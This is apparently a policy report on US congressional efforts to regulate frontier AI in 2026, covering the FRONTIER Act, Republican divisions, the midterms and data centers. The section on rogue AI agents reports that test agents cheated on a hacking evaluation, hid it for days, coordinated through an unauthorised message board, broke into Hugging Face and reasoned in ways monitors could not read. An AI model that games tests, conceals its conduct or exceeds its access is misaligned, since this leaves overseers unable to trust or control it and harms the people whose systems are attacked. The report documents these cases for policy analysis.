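Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Scalise supported preemption but told reporters he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, not Obernolte. Guthrie had put the original moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements for companies.

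The Democratic opposition was louder. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said on the day of the release that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them, Ted Lieu of California, later told Roll Call that the commission would have its own plan ready for when Democrats controlled the House the next year. If Democrats expected to win a majority, they had good reason to wait instead of compromising.

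The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed preemption. Carson's group had run advertisements against it in Trahan's state before the draft appeared. Carson argued that the draft would turn minimum standards into a maximum for states. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. The industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the audits.

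Under the draft, safety groups and populists would have given up what they had won in July 2025. Carson and Steinhauser's position was reasonable if they expected states to keep acting and Congress to offer better terms eventually. It was also risky, because the draft contained federal audits of frontier developers, which Hawley's testing bill did not, and no state can inspect a company's most dangerous work as easily as the federal government can.

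### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as developed within the larger June framework. The bill turned the framework's section on frontier models into formal legislation and left out the provisions on education and the workforce.

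The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. States could also keep passing laws to protect minors. But the act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

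The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether states could keep enforcing frontier laws they had already passed. The act also leaves a gap for smaller developers, because the federal duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the limit on state law covers developers of any AI model. A small company that built a dangerous model below the threshold might owe no reports under the act, and a state could not require them.

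The company-size tests also changed. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion. Commerce Department officials could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold without asking Congress, which is more practical than the procedure in Hawley's bill.

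The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power missing from Hawley's bill. The first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. In exchange, the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this procedure.

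In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, although the June draft had included protections for them. The bill went first to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is pending, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

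## Rogue AI agents and the Republican split, July–October 2026

On July 20, 2026, three days before House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's security staff linked unusual activity by the company's own AI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Loss of control had until then been mostly a prediction, but senators now had a case they could investigate. By late September, more than a dozen Republicans in Congress had publicly disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax". Only a few had sponsored or cosponsored a bill on the most capable models, and none of those bills had come to a vote.

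### The breach and its disclosure

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 of them. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

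The timeline did OpenAI the most political damage. OpenAI wrote in an account published on August 26 that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but had not understood what this meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the message board again. They got into Hugging Face between July 10 and 12, a week before anyone at OpenAI noticed, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so a law covering only released models would not have applied to it.

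Other companies had similar cases, including the three break-ins by Anthropic's models. Roll Call reported that AI companies had admitted their models hacked government websites, among other systems. The government website hacks probably mattered to Republicans more than their number suggests, because the party accepts federal action most readily on national security, as the chip bills showed.

### Hawley's inquiry and the warnings from inside the companies

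On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two days later, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions, asked for the company's records on rogue AI activity and set an October 1 deadline. "The American people deserve to know the details," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

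Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to Altman the same day, asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to judge its models' risks. His request could have led to regular federal oversight, whereas Hawley's letter focused on what had already gone wrong. OpenAI answered both letters by pointing to its published report.

Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the problem. OpenAI said its team had not understood what it saw, which sounds more like negligence. But Hawley's charge was fair if, as The New York Times reported on September 29, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

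By the weekend, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier", and leaders at OpenAI and Google had also called for slower development. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei had convinced him. "We must slow down development," he wrote, as quoted in Basu (2026), *Washington's AI paralysis*.

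These warnings were awkward for populists because the people asking for restraint ran the companies that populists distrusted. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans on Capitol Hill who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they dismissed the warnings as an attempt to make money. For these members, hostility to Big Tech was a reason not to act on the warnings.

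David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, replied that if the executives thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down themselves. This is a good debating point but a weak argument against a law, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors. Even a sincere executive would therefore want a rule that applied to everyone.

### The "hoax" post and the Republican leaders

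Trump dismissed the warnings in Ireland on September 13 as the work of "negative forces". He went further the next day in a series of posts, which Stan (2026) describes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

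Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, so he was arguing both that there was no danger and that he could handle it. The second argument is compatible with an executive order of the kind Steve Bannon wanted, but it implies that Congress doesn't need to act.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, disagreed within hours. "Congress has a job to do," he told reporters. He saw "potential consequential risks" in AI and said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me." He also asked for a "light touch", mentioned the race with China and complained that some people always talk about the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

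Thune's opinion matters more than any populist's because he decides which bills reach the Senate floor. He was also rewriting the AI bill that he and Amy Klobuchar had gotten through committee in the previous Congress. The new version would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Thune isn't a populist and has worked on AI for years, so his interest has little to do with anger at technology companies.

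The other Senate leaders were less encouraging. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no plan ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, who was helping with the Klobuchar bill, said his committee was working on AI legislation but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was not part of the talks and opposed both light-touch regulation and a weak federal standard that overrode state laws. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

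House Speaker Mike Johnson changed his emphasis from one appearance to the next. On September 13 he said on one program that he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", and on another that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next evening he conceded that "we may need to do something". On September 15 he said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and again rejected a moratorium, citing China. His one concrete proposal was a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and AI executives. The House left that week and did not plan to return until after the election.

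Before leaving, the House passed an AI bill that dealt with the cost of electricity for data centers. Republican leaders made floor time for it when voters were complaining about their power bills.

### The request for a vote

On September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their testing bill. According to Solender, they wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that Congress could not delay "much longer".

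Hawley was milder when he spoke to Roll Call, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". This was a shrewd way to present the bill to Republicans, since it let them vote for testing without rejecting Trump's policy. But it understated the bill, which would replace voluntary cooperation with requirements enforced by fines of at least $1 million a day.

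The incidents also helped sponsors in the House. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. That would go further than Hawley's bill, which would let the government test a dangerous model but not stop it. Another Republican, Russell Fry of South Carolina, was founding a caucus with a Democrat to represent small AI businesses and start work on a federal framework. With several plans circulating, no sponsor could show Thune or Johnson a majority.

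### The accord and the order of September 29

Two weeks later, on September 29, Johnson got his meeting. Trump hosted the chief executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Its formal names include the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The signers promised four layers of controls and audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies would monitor what their models could do and whether they behaved as intended, and would give oversight staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking. Outside evaluators would examine the models, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the controls.

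These are sensible practices, and some would have helped at OpenAI, where one team noticed a warning sign in May and nobody acted on it. But the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoing. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can ordinarily treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

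Two of the signers, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Sacks, who was advising Trump and did not sign, wrote that thanks to Trump the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The executive order that Trump signed the same day had no safety provisions. It directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and Trump asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress did so, it would have to reword bills such as S. 2938, which reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that might escape human control.

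Johnson attended the White House meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The accord made his position easier to hold, because Republicans worried about AI could now say that the companies and the president were dealing with it.

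### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held his hearing the next afternoon in the Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs and which had not written any of the main AI bills. Rand Paul, the libertarian who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, chairs the full committee (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). As subcommittee chair, Hawley could call witnesses and attract attention, but he could not move his own testing bill out of Cruz's committee.

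Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Painter mostly gave the senators evidence rather than proposals. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done.

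Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. He called the incidents "warning shots" and asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. He also wanted developers to monitor their agents and keep the models' written reasoning readable. Embedded evaluations would fill the largest gap in Hawley's testing bill because evaluators would see a model while the company was still training it or using it internally.

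The request for readable reasoning is harder to satisfy. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he knew of no reliable fix. Congress could require developers to preserve readable reasoning where it already exists, but requiring it in all cases might demand something nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

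Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was most worried about companies using AI to build better AI. LaCasse reports that Kokotajlo wanted developers to give third parties their incident logs, the share of computing power they used for safety research, and any information that would help outsiders predict how fast their models were improving. He also suggested limiting the resources companies devote to such improvement. He thought this would slow Chinese AI as well, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models.

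Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, wanted strict liability to cover damage to critical infrastructure as well as injuries and deaths. He predicted "a lot of confusing case law" if no new law passed. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed the first case the day before, suing OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group did not ask for money but sought a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

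Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff to watch their networks. He asked for better laws on sharing information about attacks and a clear federal contact for operators under attack. Gaudette's proposal would probably be the easiest of the proposals to pass because it would place no requirements on AI developers.

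Hawley repeatedly argued that companies should be liable for harm their AI agents cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." He called agents "a product" and said a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if the agent shuts down a hospital emergency room or a bank. That week, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy were announcing their bill on hacking by AI agents.

The first version would make a company pay only if it had been reckless, while "you break it, you pay for it" describes strict liability, which Ohm recommended but the Hawley–Murphy bill would not impose. Hawley may only have wanted a memorable line, but a Republican who agreed with it might not realize that the bill is less strict.

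Hawley was not sure that AI threatened humanity with extinction. He was angrier about the companies' reported request for an antitrust exemption, which he linked to their wish to write their own regulations. "No to them colluding any further," he said, a line that would have fit his 2021 speeches.

Two of Hawley's Republican colleagues sounded more like Trump, stressing competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but put continued innovation first. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared their worry about China, so the panel did not split strictly by party on the issue.

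Gallego challenged Ernst's argument against a pause by asking why China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Beijing will accept any risk, but China could restrict agents in public use while pushing ahead in its laboratories. Gallego could have replied more simply that neither Hawley's liability bill nor his testing bill would impose a pause.

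**Moody's questions.** Ashley Moody, the other Florida Republican, took a more practical approach. She spoke about fraud and harm to children, then asked the witnesses about transparency in the industry and how Congress could provide for information sharing and incident reports. She did not endorse a bill. But incident reporting may be where agreement is most likely, since a duty to report a break-in would not delay any product and so would give China no advantage. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was also concerned that companies might never disclose many of their incidents.

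The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. A day after the White House announced voluntary commitments, Kim said that Congress could not rely on such commitments, which might turn out to be "just empty declarations". Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support the testing bill. Its Republican sponsor was presiding, but according to Roll Call the other Republicans mostly stayed closer to the president.

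### Concern, signatures and votes

The widest evidence of the split comes from mid-September, when more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the cable news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story reported their responses in *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", meaning that AI might become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey also disagreed with the president. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York said Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

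Republicans rarely contradict Trump by name on a subject he cares about, so the answers are significant. But there are about 270 Republicans in Congress, and the dozen or so who were willing to talk to a reporter may not be representative. Members who call a risk serious also haven't committed to supporting a law. Tillis, who was about to retire, wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress might then write into law. Johnson defended Trump without claiming that AI was safe, saying that the president had only meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

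Signing a bill is a stronger commitment. The table shows where the main bills and drafts stood in early October 2026. The names come from sponsors' offices, bill trackers and news reports, which can miss later signatures.

| Bill | Republican backers | Committee | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (federal testing) | Hawley | Senate Commerce | Referral, September 2025 |
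| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (product liability) | Hawley | Senate Judiciary | Referral, September 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367 | Hawley | Senate Judiciary | Referral, July 2025 |
| GUARD Act (AI companions for minors) | Hawley, Britt, Cotton, Lee | Senate Judiciary | Committee approval, 22–0, April 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (hacking by agents) | Hawley | None yet | Announcement, around October 1, 2026 |
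| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (audits, reports, emergency orders) | Obernolte and two others | House Energy and Commerce | Referral, July 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Moran | House | No floor action |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (catastrophic risk) | Thune, with Cruz's help | Senate Commerce, if introduced | Unreleased draft |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (17 titles) | Blackburn | None yet | Full draft, March 2026 |

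Eight Republicans back five different plans aimed at frontier models, and no plan has more than three of them. Of the four senators Raw Story names, only Hawley is in the table. LegisLetter listed two cosponsors for his testing bill, including Blumenthal, a Democrat, so the bill had at most two Republican sponsors, including Hawley. AICOA, the antitrust bill aimed at the largest platforms, had six Republican sponsors in 2022.

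A low number of Republican cosponsors does not prove that Republicans oppose testing, because members often wait to cosponsor a bill until it looks likely to advance, and some may have been waiting for Thune's version. Even so, Cramer, Kennedy and Tillis could have cosponsored S. 2938 on any day in September, risking only Trump's displeasure.

Recorded votes are even less informative, because no committee had voted on any of the five plans. Republicans had joined unanimous committee votes on related subjects, 22–0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on children's chatbots and 42–0 in a House committee on tracking exported chips. On frontier models, nobody can yet compare senators' statements to reporters with their votes. Cruz could change that by scheduling a committee vote on the testing bill.

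### The incidents or the older hostility

Hawley's record suggests that his hostility to Big Tech came before the incidents. He endorsed licensing in 2023 and introduced the testing and liability bills in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face breach. The incidents changed his focus more than his position. They led to his bill on hacking and gave him a much better reason for the testing program, which he had first promoted by citing jobs and civil liberties.

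Tillis is the clearest counterexample. He has no record of hostility to Big Tech and was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium in 2025. He relied on a technology company's evidence when he told MS NOW that people who call the danger a hoax should look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Rogers, the candidate in Michigan, also said an executive's warning had changed his mind. Hostility to Big Tech would have led both men to doubt these sources.

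Kennedy is harder to classify. He cosponsored AICOA, so he had been willing to restrain the largest companies for years. Yet in May 2023 he was unsure about even a safety review before release, and by September 2026 he was warning about machines that no longer work for people. Something other than dislike of the companies must have changed his mind, possibly the incidents, the warnings from researchers or three years of progress in AI.

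Cramer's remark suggests that he was thinking about the election. About seven weeks before the midterms, he called Trump's position unpopular, which is a judgment about voters. A senator who spoke up for that reason might drop the issue once voters lost interest in it.

The reaction to the breach does not distinguish Republicans who feared loss of control from those who mainly resented large companies, because populists already disliked OpenAI, the company responsible. A similar attack by agents from a university or a small start-up would be a better test, since the first group would want the same investigation and the second would probably care less.

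The dates when new cosponsors joined the testing bill would also help show why Republicans supported it. If the incidents moved them, new cosponsors should appear mostly after July 2026 and include people who never supported antitrust bills or the repeal of Section 230. If the older hostility to Big Tech explains their support, the new cosponsors should come from the group that backed AICOA. Cosponsors who joined after the election would be the most informative, since senators would have less to gain from voters by then.

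The antitrust exemption that Hawley rejected may be the best test of whether a senator worries more about rogue agents or corporate power. A court might treat an agreement among several companies to slow down together as illegal collusion, so Congress might have to protect it. A senator worried mainly about rogue agents might accept a narrow exemption for safety agreements under government supervision, while one worried mainly about corporate power would refuse, as Hawley did, even if that made it harder for the companies to slow down. Hawley could answer that he doesn't trust the companies to keep such an agreement honestly, and a vote on a supervised exemption would show how many Republicans share that distrust.

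## Republican voters, campaign money and the midterm elections, 2026

By the fall of 2026 most Republican voters wanted more regulation of AI, but there is little evidence that many of them chose a candidate over the issue. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, angered them more directly, because people could see the buildings and blame them for higher power bills. On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In the new Senate, an AI safety bill that every Democrat supports will need four Republican votes to reach 60, down from 13, and 11 to override a veto by Trump.

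### What Republicans told pollsters

In October 2026, 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So did 74 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents. Among all respondents, 66 percent wanted more regulation, up from 60 percent in December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less.

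Navigator is a progressive polling project, and progressives benefit from evidence that Republican voters disagree with Trump. But Rasmussen Reports, a pollster that conservatives often cite, got a similar overall result. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, reported that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

A third poll, *Trump and AI*, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, just after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. It asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73 percent to 18, and Democrats by 80 to 10. The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample. If about 40 percent of respondents were Republicans, their margin was slightly more than 6 points, which is much too small to change the result.

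The AP-NORC Center, a nonpartisan polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed adults that same month. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. If Republicans make up 40 percent of adults, at least half of them must have agreed, even if everyone else did.

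### How the wording matters

The word "safety" is easy to support, and Republicans who chose it may have had different risks in mind, such as rogue agents, chatbots talking to their children, or telephone scams. The question in *Trump and AI* also gave no downside to choosing safety. It did not mention China, which Republican leaders usually cite when they oppose AI rules. Fewer Republicans would probably choose safety if the question asked them to accept slower progress, even if China might take the lead.

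The wording of a poll question can also raise support. AP-NORC's respondents were more united on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control than on whether AI was moving too fast. In a Harvard/Harris poll, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word "bipartisan" probably raised support among Republicans, who might otherwise have imagined an agency run by Democrats.

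These comparisons are only suggestive, because the questions differed in more than one way. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without the mention. With 200 Republicans in each half, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance, so the poll would need a larger sample than most.

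The survey closest to Hawley's testing bill came out in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, describes strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for tests designed by the government. The bill's sponsors can fairly claim that their general idea is popular, but not that voters have accepted details such as the fine of at least $1 million a day.

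### Support and salience

AI was still a secondary issue for voters choosing a candidate. Navigator's respondents increasingly wanted Congress and the president to make AI a priority, but they ranked it below inflation and the economy. Smith (2026) observes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Another 42 percent were not sure about the policy, and 18 percent disapproved of it, fewer than the 23 percent who disapproved of his presidency as a whole. AI therefore does not seem to have driven Republicans away from him.

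So a Republican senator risks little with these voters by opposing a testing bill, and also risks little by supporting one, because few Republicans put innovation first. When most voters agree on an issue but do not care much about it, senators can give more weight to donors, party leaders and the president. AICOA, the antitrust bill, also polled well but never reached the Senate floor.

### The two campaign networks

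Most of the AI money in the election came from super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

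Public First, the rival network to Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Each network has a separate arm for each party. The Republican arms are Leading the Future's American Mission and Public First's Defending Our Values.

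The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Their biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York City, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also favored regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

After that, both networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had a little over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

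The table shows four general elections in which one of the networks backed a Republican. The spending figures and vote shares come from Sataua. The vote shares are from the count on the morning after the election.

| Contest | Republican | Supporting groups and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham | American Mission and Building the Future, $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
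| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint | American Mission, $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th House district | Scott Singer | Defending Our Values, $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts | Defending Our Values, $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Darline Graham had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and attacked her over the industry's money. Ricketts, the only one of the four to win, had sponsored one of the chip-export bills.

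*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) covers spending by more groups than the two networks. By late October, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent about $11 million supporting candidates and nearly $10 million attacking them, including about $9 million attacking Republicans.

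The skeptics' main target was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had by then sponsored a bill to protect consumers from the cost of data centers. Other Republicans could conclude that moving toward the skeptics' position would not stop the attacks, so campaign money might not create the Republican supporters of AI safety that some hope for.

### What the results can show

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results give some support to that claim. Leading the Future lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most, and Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

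But most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, in an election when Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Singer, funded by the safety network, did about as badly as Flint, funded by the industry. In Alaska, Mary Peltola beat a Republican senator after campaigning on prices, telling voters that "everything costs too much" (Hanson (2026), *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Graham might have lost in South Carolina without the industry's help.

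Ohio is even harder to interpret. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, while AI skeptics attacked his opponent, Husted. Brown won by about four points, but the result doesn't show how much AI, crypto, Trump or the cost of living contributed to Husted's defeat.

Win rates are also poor evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the crypto network Fairshake could advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats, so its victories there reveal very little about its influence.

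A more useful test would compare Republicans in similar districts, some with AI money and some without, to see whether the first group did worse than the national swing predicted. Even that comparison would be flawed, because the networks did not choose their candidates at random.

The results show that the industry's money could not protect a Republican in a bad year. That may matter in Congress. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power over lawmakers came from fear, and the same is probably true of a network modeled on Fairshake. But a senator from a safe Republican state worries mainly about a primary, where far fewer people vote and each dollar has more effect. Crypto groups did best in primaries, and $20 million would fund campaigns in several of them.

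### Data centers as a local grievance

People who have never heard of a frontier model can still notice a data center's construction site, its constant hum or a larger power bill. Rouhandeh cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their community. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

Republican politicians were slower to turn against data centers. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on the issue from 1 (most skeptical) to 5 (most supportive). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

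Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act in February 2026. It would require data centers to have their own power source, so that other customers would not pay for it, and to disclose their current and expected utility use. In September Hawley introduced another bill to end special tax breaks for data centers that large technology companies build in low-income areas.

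Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment that their data centers need. Trump said he would sign it. The House passed a measure with the same aim by a wide margin, though it would only have forced state regulators to consider such requirements, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Husted's bill failed in the Senate in the fall, and his office blamed Democrats for blocking it. Democrats may have thought the bill too weak, and they had little reason to give Husted a victory during a close race.

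Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire." But he lost his seat in November, 46.1 percent to 50.9 percent, in a state that had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932 (Stanton and Bickerton (2026), *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*).

**Hawley's national moratorium.** A week after the election, Hawley posted a list of five things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority, including imposing a moratorium on data centers, suspending the gas tax and defunding Planned Parenthood. He was the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to a Washington Examiner article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) suggests Marshall, Husted, Blumenthal, Sanders and the Georgia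 Democrat Raphael Warnock as partners. Of these, only Sanders had supported a national halt, and the two Republicans, Marshall and Husted, were about to leave the Senate.

Democrats had gone further. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill in March. In mid-November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

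### A path to safety laws or a substitute

The two moratoriums would end on different conditions. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would pause construction while Congress wrote rules for AI, so the companies would have a strong reason to accept rules quickly. Hawley's spokesperson said his moratorium would last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing "no rate increases". Congress could meet that condition without passing any rule on AI models.

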